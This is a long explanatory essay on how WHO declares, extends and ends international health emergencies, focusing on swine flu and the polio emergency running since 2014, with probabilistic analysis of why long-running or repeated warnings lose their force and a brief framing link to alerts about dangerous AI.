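# How Long-Running and Repeated Emergency Declarations Lose Their Force: Polio, Swine Flu and Lessons for AI Alerts

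## What is an international health emergency, and how is one declared and ended?

An emergency declaration is a formal statement by an authority that a situation is serious enough to call for unusual action. In international public health, the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, does this by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It has declared nine since 2009. The first, for swine flu, drew complaints that WHO had frightened people needlessly. The second, for polio, began in May 2014 and is still in effect. These two cases raise the question of whether people take an alarm less seriously when they come to think it overblown, or when it lasts a long time. People who design alerts about dangerous AI face the same question, because some of those alerts could stay active for years.

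WHO's power to declare an international health emergency comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind every member state that does not opt out. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* (Broberg, 2020) traces them to an 1851 conference where European states tried to agree on how to fight cholera. By the end of the twentieth century, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, member states rewrote them to cover any event that might become an international emergency, and the new version took effect in June 2007. Member states amended the regulations again in 2024, and the amendments have applied to most countries since 19 September 2025.

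### The three tests

The amended text, which governments received with WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines a PHEIC by three conditions:

- The event is extraordinary.
- It poses a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease.
- It may require a coordinated international response.

The wording is loose because it sets no threshold for cases or deaths and the IHR do not define "extraordinary". Two of the conditions concern what might happen, so a declaration can be correct when WHO makes it even if the disease later turns out to be mild.

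WHO made its most recent declaration on 17 May 2026, over an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) addresses each condition in turn. As evidence that the event was extraordinary, it cites eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. It also gives reasons to think the real outbreak was much larger: eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and at least four health workers had died. No approved vaccine or treatment exists for Bundibugyo, the species of Ebola virus involved. As evidence of international spread, it cites two confirmed patients in Kampala, Uganda's capital, who had both travelled from the DRC. On coordination, it states in one sentence that countries would have to work together to find out how far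 the outbreak reached and to control it.

So WHO declared an emergency based on ten confirmed cases and a well-founded guess about the unconfirmed ones. The guess was right, and by 24 November the DRC had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

### From first report to declaration

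The process normally starts when a government learns of a worrying event on its territory. Officials then answer four questions annexed to the IHR: is the health impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must always notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox and polio caused by the wild virus.

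Governments have a reason to hesitate to report an outbreak, because the news drives away tourists and trade. Broberg explains that the drafters of the 2005 rules allowed for this by letting WHO also act on information from journalists, researchers and charities. WHO must then ask the country's government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus since 2017, alone makes the decision. He consults the affected country and seeks the views of an Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts he picks from a standing roster. The panel should include at least one expert nominated by the country. If he and the country cannot agree within 48 hours on whether the event is an emergency, he can still declare one after hearing the committee. He must weigh the committee's advice along with the scientific evidence,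 the country's information, and the risks of harm to health, spread and disruption to international traffic.

The committee only advises the Director-General. In July 2022 nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, and Tedros declared one anyway. In May 2026 he declared a PHEIC over Ebola without first convening a committee, which he said no Director-General had ever done (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a "pandemic emergency", a higher level that the 2024 amendments created.

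After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to governments on how to handle people, goods and transport. They can range from screening departing passengers to taking no special measures. The recommendations for Ebola followed on 22 May, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

### Time limits, review and ending

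The only time limits in the system are in Article 15 of the IHR, and they apply to the temporary recommendations, not to the emergency itself. The recommendations "automatically expire three months after their issuance", though the Director-General may extend or modify them for up to three months at a time. They also "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the determination" of the emergency to which they relate. The Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, is normally held in May, so this last limit falls between one and two years after the declaration, depending on the month. The 2024 amendments kept all three limits and only added a mention of the new pandemic emergency. WHO has nevertheless kept issuing temporary recommendations for polio for more than a decade past the Assembly limit.

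The IHR also set no timetable for reviewing whether an emergency should continue. In practice, reviews happen when the recommendations are about to expire, because the Director-General has to consult the committee again before renewing them. The Ebola emergency has followed this pattern. The committee met again on 18 August, four days before the first recommendations would have lapsed, and Tedros kept the emergency in force, according to his report in WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee met a third time on 17 November. The next day he again decided that the outbreak remained a PHEIC, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and a week later he issued updated recommendations. The emergency was still in force at the start of December 2026.

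An emergency ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected countries and the committee, decides that the event no longer meets the definition. Affected countries may propose ending it but cannot end it themselves. The definition is therefore the only limit on how long an emergency lasts, and it is poorly suited to that role. A disease that threatens to cross borders for ten years will pose a risk to other countries throughout that time, and will probably need coordination throughout as well. The only condition that might stop being met just because time has passed is that the event be "extraordinary", a word the IHR do not define.

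The IHR also let WHO issue standing recommendations for continuing health risks. Like temporary recommendations, these are non-binding, but they are meant for routine use and can be issued when no emergency is in force. The procedure is slower because the Director-General consults a different expert body, the Review Committee, and submits the recommendations to the next World Health Assembly. According to ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law, the IHR set no maximum duration for standing recommendations. WHO gave those for COVID-19 an end date of 30 April 2025, almost two years after the COVID-19 emergency ended. Article 15 also lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations after a PHEIC ends, to prevent the disease from returning or to detect it early.

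### The nine emergencies

The table gives lengths to the nearest month, and counts the two emergencies still in force up to 5 December 2026.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1N1 influenza (swine flu) | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 16 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In force | 151 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 20 |
| Zika virus and linked birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 10 |
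| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 10 |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 13 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force | 7 |

The seven emergencies that have ended had a median length of 13 months, and only COVID-19 lasted more than two years. The polio emergency has lasted longer than those seven combined, which total about 118 months. Because of it, WHO has had at least one global health emergency in force every day since 5 May 2014. It had three at once in early 2016, in the first half of 2020, and from July 2022 to May 2023.

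### A legal switch and a public signal

A declaration has two functions, one of which is legal. Before a declaration, WHO generally may not share a government's reports with other governments, with exceptions such as confirmed international spread. Once an emergency is declared, WHO may share them. The Director-General must then issue temporary recommendations, and since the 2024 amendments WHO must also work to get vaccines, treatments and other health products to the countries that need them. Some powers and duties therefore exist only while a declaration is in force.

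Other institutions have tied their own procedures to WHO's emergency declarations. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) promotes a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days. In *Day Zero* (2026), it counted those days for the Bundibugyo virus from WHO's declaration. Reza Khabook, a doctoral researcher in law, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that during COVID-19 governments routinely cited the PHEIC in executive decrees, and that courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful and proportionate.

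Still, a declaration does little by itself. The recommendations are not binding, and WHO has little money of its own to spend. Three days after declaring the Ebola emergency, Tedros put the total from its emergency fund at US$3.9 million. Any larger response depends on governments and donors choosing to act.

A declaration is therefore important as a public signal to health ministries, donors, hospitals, newspapers and travellers that an event differs from the many outbreaks WHO handles without declaring an emergency. Tedros said he declared one quickly in May 2026 partly because of the need to "mobilise an effective and international response".

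A declaration can alert governments without getting them to follow the advice that comes with it, as happened in 2026. WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade over the outbreak. Völkerrechtsblog recounts that within days, the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days.

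Such behaviour does not prove that declarations have lost force. Broberg notes that several member states also disregarded the recommendations in 2009, when WHO had never declared a PHEIC before, so fatigue cannot explain it. He attributes poor compliance to other causes: some countries lack the money to comply, some are unable or unwilling to report outbreaks quickly, and some prefer their own travel and trade restrictions. To show that declarations have lost force, one would have to show that compliance has fallen from a starting point that was already low.

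A declaration's legal effect does not weaken with use. A temporary recommendation on polio has the same legal standing in 2026 as it had in 2014. But a declaration's effect as a warning depends on its audience. People may stop believing it because they remember an earlier warning that came to little and conclude that WHO is exaggerating. Critics of the swine flu declaration warned of this. People may also stop noticing a declaration that has been in force for so long that it no longer prompts them to do anything new, even if they would readily agree that the danger is real. This is the worry about polio. A survey could in principle distinguish the two problems, because people who have stopped believing know about the emergency and think it overblown, while those who have stopped noticing may be surprised to learn that there is one.

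## How can a warning lose its force?

A warning changes behaviour only if people notice it, take it as evidence of danger, and judge that protecting themselves is worth the cost. Four mechanisms can break this sequence, alone or together:

- Lost credibility: people conclude that the source raises the alarm too readily.
- Lost information: the alert is on whatever happens, so people learn nothing from it.
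- Habituation: people stop reacting to something they have met many times.
- Competition and cost: newer problems take people's attention, or protection becomes too expensive.

"Declaration fatigue" means that the response to emergency declarations weakens because authorities repeat them or never end them. The term does not distinguish between these two causes.

### Lost credibility

A false alarm is a warning followed by no harm, or by far milder harm than expected. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much false alarms should weaken the next warning.

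Suppose that 5% of new outbreaks are dangerous. A health agency sounds the alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones and for 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 outbreaks, 50 are dangerous and 45 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 are harmless, but 95 of them set it off too. So the probability of danger after an alarm is 45 out of 140, or about 32%:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

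If the agency instead sounds the alarm for 40% of harmless outbreaks, it raises 380 false alarms. The probability that an outbreak is dangerous, given an alarm, is then 45 out of 425, or about 11%.

Whether people should act on 32% or 11% depends on how much precautions cost and how much loss they would avoid. Suppose precautions cost C whatever happens, and going without them brings a probability p of an extra loss L, counting only the harm they would have avoided. Under the cost-loss rule, precautions are worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. If closing a market costs $20,000 and would avoid $100,000 of losses in a dangerous outbreak, the threshold is 20%. The market's owner should therefore close it after an alarm from the first agency (32%) but not after one from the second (11%).

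The second agency's alarm raises the owner's estimate of the risk from 5% to 11%, which is still too low to justify closing, so she can ignore it without being tired or careless. She would close if the agency sounded the alarm for fewer than about 19% of harmless outbreaks, but she stays open once the rate rises above that threshold. Someone considering an easier precaution, such as washing hands more often, would still follow the second agency. When an agency is losing credibility, people will therefore probably stop following its most burdensome advice first.

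How people respond to alarms depends on the false-alarm rate they perceive, and they can easily misjudge it. Even the better agency's alarms are false 68% of the time because dangerous outbreaks are rare. People remember those false alarms and seldom hear about the 855 harmless outbreaks for which the agency rightly stayed quiet. If they expect most alarms to precede a disaster, they will distrust an agency whose advice is worth following. A correct alarm can also look false afterwards if people acted on it and prevented the harm.

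The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who had studied false alarms and fear since the 1960s, called this loss of credibility the "false alarm effect" in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. The wording of a warning may affect how much credibility is lost. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a laboratory game, based on the cost-loss rule, in which players received forecasts in different forms. Probabilities were better than recommendations alone at getting players to take precautions. Recommendations alone suffered more from the cry-wolf effect because they conveyed false certainty, though they were better at getting players to carry on as normal. Combining the two captured most of the benefit of each. A PHEIC is closer to a recommendation alone, since the Director-General either declares one or does not, and attaches no probability.

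### Lost information

Now suppose the alarm sounds for every outbreak, dangerous or harmless. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger then stays at 5%. An alarm's strength as evidence depends on the ratio between its chance of sounding when there is danger and its chance of sounding when there is none. That ratio is 9 and 2.25 for the two agencies above. It is 1 for an alarm that always sounds, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind. This is the extreme case of signal decay, a fall in how much people can learn from a warning, whether or not they are tired of it.

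The polio emergency shows how a long run of identical decisions makes each one less informative. The Emergency Committee on polio held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The first meeting led to the declaration, and each of the other 44 led to an extension. The May decision was unanimous, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*.

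An observer who knew nothing else could estimate the chance of a 46th finding with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For polio, s and n are both 45, so the probability is 46/47, or about 98%.

In information theory, the less probable an event is, the more information it carries. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Another extension of the polio emergency would carry about 0.03 bits, while a decision to end it would carry about 5.6 bits. The table shows how this gap grows as identical findings accumulate.

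| Findings so far, all of an emergency | Chance of another | Bits from another | Bits from an ending or refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.07 | 4.5 |
| 45 | 98% | 0.03 | 5.6 |

On this measure, all 45 findings together carried about 5.5 bits of information, slightly less than ending the emergency at the next meeting would carry alone. It would be sensible for a journalist to ignore the next extension but put the end of the emergency on the front page.

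The model is too crude for its exact figures to be reliable, and they depend on the starting assumption. Another standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, roughly halves the information in an extension and raises the information in an ending to 6.5 bits. The rule also assumes that the observer has no evidence except the run of past decisions. Laplace himself made this point about his best-known example, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is far higher for anyone who understands why it rises. Similarly, someone who follows polio knows whether the virus is still spreading and would predict the committee's decision from that. The model also treats each decision as a yes or no, although the Director-General can change the recommendations when he extends them, and such a change may be informative.

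The calculation's most important limitation is that it measures how surprising WHO's decision is, rather than how much evidence the decision provides about polio. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger has passed, and is sure that WHO will extend the emergency if it has not. If WHO would wrongly extend it only 10% of the time after the danger had passed, an extension raises the observer's belief in a continuing danger to 91%. If WHO would wrongly extend it 90% of the time, an extension raises that belief to only 53%. If the danger was present at every past meeting, the observer cannot tell from past extensions how often WHO would wrongly extend an emergency. WHO could help observers judge this by publishing exit criteria, which are conditions, stated in advance, under which an alert ends.

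The system as a whole also becomes less informative. Because the polio PHEIC has been in force since May 2014, someone who hears only that the world is in a global health emergency learns nothing that distinguishes this week from any other since then.

### Habituation

Habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, and it does not require a brain. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched but eventually leaves them open if the touching continues. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when disturbed but also stops responding if the disturbance continues. Reacting interferes with photosynthesis in *Mimosa* and with feeding in *Stentor*.

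Gershman models this as a problem of inference. An organism receives noisy signals and uses them to estimate the strength of whatever is causing them. It then responds according to the probability that this strength is above a danger threshold:

response = Φ((estimate − threshold) / uncertainty)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the threshold into a probability. If the estimate is one unit below the threshold and the uncertainty is one unit, the response is 16%. If repetition then halves the uncertainty without changing the estimate, the response falls to 2%, because the organism has become surer that the stimulus is harmless. If the estimate is one unit above the threshold, the same halving raises the response from 84% to 98%. Repetition can therefore strengthen a response as well as weaken it. Experiments show both effects, and responses to very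 intense stimuli may not fade noticeably.

In this model, habituation means learning that a signal is not a threat, so it looks much like lost credibility. But in the experiments Gershman summarises, habituation has several features that distrust should not have. The response recovers at least partly after a break from the stimulus, though it fades faster when the stimulus returns. The fading is partly specific to the original stimulus, so a different one gets a stronger response. A strong new stimulus can also revive the response to the old one (dishabituation). Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) add in *Context-Specific Habituation* that habituation can be tied to the setting in which it developed. People who distrust an agency have no reason to trust it again after two weeks without alerts, or because the alerts have changed colour.

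Habituation to warnings has also appeared in brain scans. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people 20 computer security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each in random order. Another 20 screenshots appeared only once, to check that any decline was not just tiredness. Activity changed with repetition in 15 brain areas. It fell steadily over the six viewings in 13 of them and rose in the other two, which belong to a network associated with mind wandering.

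Some brain areas, including one linked to the anticipation of unpleasant events, responded more strongly to the warnings than to the screenshots. Yet in those areas the response to warnings faded about as fast as the response to screenshots, without any warning turning out to be false. However, the participants were young members of a university community with nothing at stake. They only pressed a key to indicate whether each image was common in their experience, so the study shows fading brain activity but does not show that anyone would have ignored a real threat.

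*Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Part of that drop may be harmless, since nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a message they already know. It becomes a problem when the text changes and people still spend only two seconds on it.

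Some fading may even be useful. *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* (Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues, 2025) models a slow memory process that dampens the response to a recurring signal, and calculates how much information the response carries about the signal. The gain in information was greatest at an intermediate level of habituation. The model also reproduced the main pattern in neural recordings from a zebrafish larva that repeatedly saw a looming shape. Findings about molecules and fish larvae may not apply to health ministries, but they are a reason not to treat every weaker reaction as a fault.

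Habituation is generally stronger when stimuli are more frequent, and laboratory repetitions are usually seconds or minutes apart. *Anticipatory and reactive mechanisms of habituation to visual distractors* notes that people who have learned to ignore an irrelevant distraction on a screen may go on ignoring it for days or weeks. But reviews of the polio emergency are supposed to come every three months, which leaves ample time for the response to recover. Habituation in the strict sense is therefore a doubtful explanation for indifference to those reviews, though a better one for people overlooking a banner that is on their screen every day.

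### Competition and cost

People can notice a warning, believe it and learn from it, and still do less about it over time, partly because they have other problems. The economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in a 1972 article on environmental politics, "Up and Down with Ecology". His "issue-attention cycle" begins with a problem that exists but has not yet caught the public's attention. The public then becomes alarmed about the problem and enthusiastic about solving it. Next, people realise how much real progress would require, and their interest gradually declines. In the last stage, the issue is no longer at the centre of public concern, whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

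*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested Downs's idea on US government organisations, found that their activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. If that holds for health emergencies, a declaration can help start new programmes for only a limited period, however long it stays in force.

News coverage of COVID-19 declined for several reasons at once. Harjuniemi (2022), in *A topic among others*, interviewed 18 Finnish journalists who had covered the pandemic extensively. He separates issue fatigue, in which reporters run out of angles and audiences lose interest, from issue competition, in which a more newsworthy subject takes the space, as COVID-19 took it from climate change in early 2020. He also found that coverage fell because the pandemic changed, for instance when vaccines arrived, and because editors were trying not to exaggerate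 the threat. In September 2021 the largest Finnish daily, *Helsingin Sanomat*, decided to give less prominence to infection counts and more to vaccinations, deaths and hospital admissions. This decision should not be counted as fatigue, because it was a considered judgement about which numbers still mattered.

The decline is not inevitable. Harjuniemi cites research showing that Chinese coverage of COVID-19 rose and fell much as the cycle predicts, while coverage in the United States stayed high throughout the first months. Spanish coverage remained high during 2020 and 2021. A problem that keeps disrupting daily life may hold attention far longer than one that most people only read about.

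People may respond less to a warning as responding becomes more expensive, even if they follow it as closely as before. After the first agency's alarm, the market owner believes there is a 32% chance of danger, and she closes because closing costs only 20% of the loss it would avoid. If the alert continues, her savings run down and her customers find other suppliers, so each further month of closure may cost more than the last. Once the cost reaches 40% of the avoidable loss, she should reopen, although her estimate of the danger is still 32%. The chance of danger needed to justify closing also rises if the avoidable loss shrinks, as it does when vaccination makes infection less harmful. Competing emergencies weaken the response partly for a similar reason. A health ministry with one team of outbreak specialists gives up more by keeping them on an old emergency once a new one has begun.

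### Why a true warning can fade

Lost credibility is the only one of the four mechanisms that requires a false alarm, or something people take for one, because people must come to believe that the source sounds the alarm when there is no danger. The others need only time or repetition. Imagine a town below a volcano that geologists correctly keep on alert for ten years because the risk of an eruption remains high. The town's response weakens even though the geologists have made no mistake. Residents know about the risk after the first month, so they learn little from later bulletins. They stop noticing the warning sign on the road into town. A flood in the next valley displaces the volcano in the local news, and the cost to the town of not building on the slopes grows each year.

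A true warning about an unlikely disaster can also lose credibility, because people may mistake it for a false alarm. If geologists correctly warn that a volcano has a 5% chance of erupting each year, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without an eruption. Those ten quiet years would be only weak evidence that the geologists were wrong, though some residents will conclude that they were. A resident who at first thought a 5% annual risk and no risk equally likely should, after the ten years, still give the 5% figure a 37% chance of being right. People are less likely to misread warnings about polio this way, because the virus keeps infecting people and laboratories keep detecting it.

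### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism should leave different traces in surveys and experiments.

| Mechanism | What people would report or do | What should bring the response back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost credibility | They know about the alert, think it exaggerated, and doubt the same source on other subjects | A better record, or proof that the record is better than they thought |
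| Lost information | They accept that the danger is real, but a renewal does not change their estimate of it | An ending or a change of level that depends visibly on the danger |
| Habituation | They overlook the familiar alert but react to one that looks different | A rest, or a new appearance |
| Competition and cost | They know about the alert and believe it, but give other priorities or the expense as reasons for not acting | The end of a rival crisis, or cheaper precautions |

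Experiments would be more convincing than surveys, because people do not always know why they ignored something. A researcher could send the same warning to two randomly chosen groups and change only its design for one. If that group responded more strongly, it would suggest habituation, because a new colour adds no information about the danger. Giving one group an accurate account of the source's past alarms would test whether lost credibility was the problem, and paying part of the cost of precautions would test whether expense was. To separate lost information from habituation, the researcher could announce that the alert had ended. People who had been learning nothing from the renewals should notice at once, while people who had stopped looking might miss the announcement.

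The timing of a decline also helps identify its cause. Lost credibility should cause a drop after an alarm that people think was false, and competition should cause one when another crisis begins. Habituation should increase with the number of exposures and partly reverse after a break. Totals, such as the number of news stories or donations, are much weaker evidence when nobody has recorded what the audience knew and believed, because any of the four mechanisms could reduce them.

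## Why has polio been an international emergency since 2014?

WHO declared polio an international emergency in 2014 because the virus had begun crossing borders again just as the campaign to eradicate it seemed close to success. The emergency was still in force after the Emergency Committee's 46th meeting, on 30 September 2026. The committee has cited different dangers at different times, and most of them were real. But its conditions for lifting emergency measures apply to individual countries, not to the emergency as a whole.

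Polioviruses spread mainly through human faeces and contaminated water. Most infections go unnoticed, but a few cause paralysis. A model described in *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* estimated that travellers carried 665 polio infections out of nine affected countries in 2014, and that more than 99% of these caused no symptoms. One paralysed child is therefore a sign of many unseen infections, and a country with few cases may still be exporting the virus.

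### The declaration of May 2014

Wild poliovirus, the naturally circulating kind, almost stopped spreading between countries from January 2012 to April 2013. By the end of 2013, however, 60% of cases resulted from international spread, and there was growing evidence that adult travellers were carrying the virus. In the first four months of 2014, when transmission is normally low, the virus spread from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq, and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. The committee cited these facts as its grounds for an emergency (WHO, 2014). The high-transmission season was about to begin, and many polio-free countries were too damaged by conflict to contain an outbreak.

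The committee met on 28 and 29 April and unanimously found that the spread of polio met all three conditions for a PHEIC. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared one on 5 May. Polio harmed few people that year compared with other diseases, but the committee pointed to its resurgence after a quiet period and to the risk that eradication would fail.

WHO's first temporary recommendations separated the three countries that were exporting the virus (Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria) from seven other infected countries. WHO advised all ten to declare national emergencies over polio. It also advised the three exporters to make sure that residents and long-term visitors had a dose of vaccine, and a certificate to prove it, before travelling abroad. The other seven were advised to encourage such vaccination. An exporting country could drop the measures after six months without a new export if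 it could document high-quality eradication work everywhere it was needed. Otherwise it had to wait twelve months.

These criteria set out how countries could leave the list of exporters, and some did leave. By February 2016 only Pakistan and Afghanistan were on it. WHO's 2014 statement contained no equivalent criteria for ending the emergency itself, though Chan asked the committee to reassess the situation in three months and noted that some countries might need the measures for longer.

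According to *Achieving the end game*, a 2019 paper on polio diplomacy in Pakistan, WHO declared the emergency primarily to build political support for fighting polio and to activate its power to make temporary recommendations. If so, the declaration was partly a tool for a campaign already under way, which may help explain why it has been hard to end.

### Wild cases since the declaration

The table shows how many people wild poliovirus is known to have paralysed each year. The 2026 figure is the count as of the 46th meeting.

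| Year | Wild poliovirus cases |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | 359 |
| 2015 | 74 |
| 2016 | 37 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026 | 29 so far |

Cases fell by 94% between 2014 and 2017, then rose eightfold by 2019, according to totals in WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020). The statement also lists Nigeria's 2016 cases as the most recent wild cases outside Pakistan and Afghanistan at the time. Cases fell to six in 2021, but there were 99 in 2024. The 2026 count has probably grown since the 46th meeting. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026), published on 24 October, put global cases at 48, though its headline left unclear whether all were wild.

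Polio had the same emergency status in 2014, when there were 359 cases, as in 2021, when there were six, so nobody could have followed how the number of cases changed from the status alone.

### How the reasons changed

The first major reason the committee added was vaccine-derived poliovirus. The oral polio vaccine contains live but weakened virus, which vaccinated children shed in their faeces. The virus soon dies out if most children nearby are immune, but where weak immunisation has left many unprotected, it can pass from child to child for months and mutate until it can cause paralysis again.

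WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting regarding the international spread* (2016) lists six outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio in 2015, in Ukraine, Madagascar, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Guinea. By then the committee was treating both vaccine-derived and wild virus as grounds for the emergency.

The problem grew after April 2016, when countries removed the type 2 strain from the oral vaccine because wild type 2 virus no longer existed and the vaccine strain was causing outbreaks. Children born after the change had little protection in the gut against type 2 virus that was still circulating. Health workers could stop an outbreak with a special type 2 oral vaccine, at the risk of starting another. Tedros called this a "vicious cycle" in his opening remarks to the committee in June 2020, according to WHO's *Statement of the twenty-fifth polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020).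 He hoped a new version of the vaccine would break it.

Vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused 378 cases in 2019 and 409 in 2020 up to 5 October. It also began to cross borders regularly, though the committee had earlier considered such spread rare. In October 2020 WHO listed 24 countries as infected with some kind of poliovirus. Dharmapalan, John and colleagues (2024), in *Polio*, counted only two countries where wild virus was still endemic in 2023 and 2024, but 20 that reported polio outbreaks.

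In 2019 laboratories also found wild virus in sewage in Iran, close to the border with Pakistan. It was the first known export beyond Pakistan and Afghanistan since 2014. WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-first IHR Emergency Committee Regarding the International Spread* (2019) judges the risk of international spread to be the highest since the declaration, citing this export, rising cases in Pakistan and growing refusal of vaccines.

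COVID-19 then disrupted vaccination. Between late February and October 2020, 28 countries postponed more than 60 polio campaigns. Wild cases were up 42% on the same period of 2019, and positive environmental samples were up 70%. The actual spread may have been worse, because surveillance had weakened too. The pandemic also drew on polio-funded staff and equipment, worth $104 million across more than 50 countries according to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Seventh Polio IHR Emergency Committee*.

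By late 2020, the emergency covered a different mix of viruses in different countries, with some different causes. Because one declaration covered both wild and vaccine-derived virus, progress against one could not end the emergency while the other was spreading. In mid-2018, wild virus had not crossed a border for most of a year, but vaccine-derived outbreaks were multiplying. If WHO had declared two emergencies, it might at least have had to consider ending the one for wild virus.

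The expected date of eradication has also kept moving, so an emergency that lasts until eradication has no predictable end. Gulf Times' *Fight against polio coming to a close*, a commentary for World Polio Day in October 2016, expressed hope that it would be the last such day before eradication. In August 2023 the committee was working towards a target of stopping wild virus by the end of that year. WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024), from July 2024, gives 2026 as the target for certifying that wild virus is gone. Four months later the target was 2027, according to WHO's *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024).

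### Past the limit of the second Assembly

The World Health Assembly met in May 2014, shortly after the declaration, and again in May 2015. On a plain reading of the second-Assembly limit, the temporary recommendations for polio should therefore have ended in May 2015.

WHO's full statements from February 2016, August 2018 and November 2018 do not mention this limit, although both 2018 statements discuss how long the emergency has lasted. According to the statements, the Director-General "determined" after each meeting that the polio situation "continues to constitute" a PHEIC and extended the recommendations for three months. Three legal defences of this practice are possible, but all have problems.

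The verb "continues" implies a single emergency. WHO could argue instead that each three-month renewal is a new determination that restarts the Assembly clock, but then the Director-General could never reach the limit.

WHO could also argue that vaccine-derived outbreaks were a new event. The committee first reviewed them together with wild virus in November 2015, so this would have justified some extra time, but only until the second Assembly after that date, in May 2017.

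A third argument would be that the current recommendations are new because the Director-General has revised them so often. But the limit runs from the determination of the emergency they relate to, however recent the recommendations are.

Member states kept the limit when they amended the IHR in 2024, although WHO had been exceeding it for nine years. They may have accepted polio as an exception, or they may not have considered the point. Either way, countries have little reason to mount a legal challenge to advice they are free to ignore.

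The practice still affects how people understand the alert. The Assembly limit was the closest the rules came to setting a deadline for WHO to end its emergency advice or find another legal basis for it. Once WHO passed that limit without explanation, observers had no date when they could expect a decision other than renewal.

### The committee's own doubts

In April 2018 the committee voted unanimously to continue the emergency, although wild virus had paralysed only 22 people in the previous year and had not crossed a border since October. In excerpts republished in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Emergencies :: Polio this week as of 8 May 2018* (2018), the committee argued that low case numbers increased the risk of global complacency, and that ending the PHEIC could add to it. It also argued that international spread would do more damage than before, because it would delay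 eradication when the goal was so close.

On this reasoning, a low number of cases was a reason to keep the emergency, and a year later so was a high number. If good news and bad news both lead to renewal, observers learn little about polio from a renewal. The definition of a PHEIC also doesn't include complacency. It concerns the event and the risk it poses, rather than how people might react if WHO ended the emergency.

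By November 2018, wild poliovirus was again crossing the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan in both directions, and in 2019 cases rose sharply. This supports the committee's judgement that the risk had not passed, and is a good answer to the charge that it was inventing reasons to extend the emergency. It is weaker evidence that the declaration was preventing complacency, since the reversal happened while the declaration was in force.

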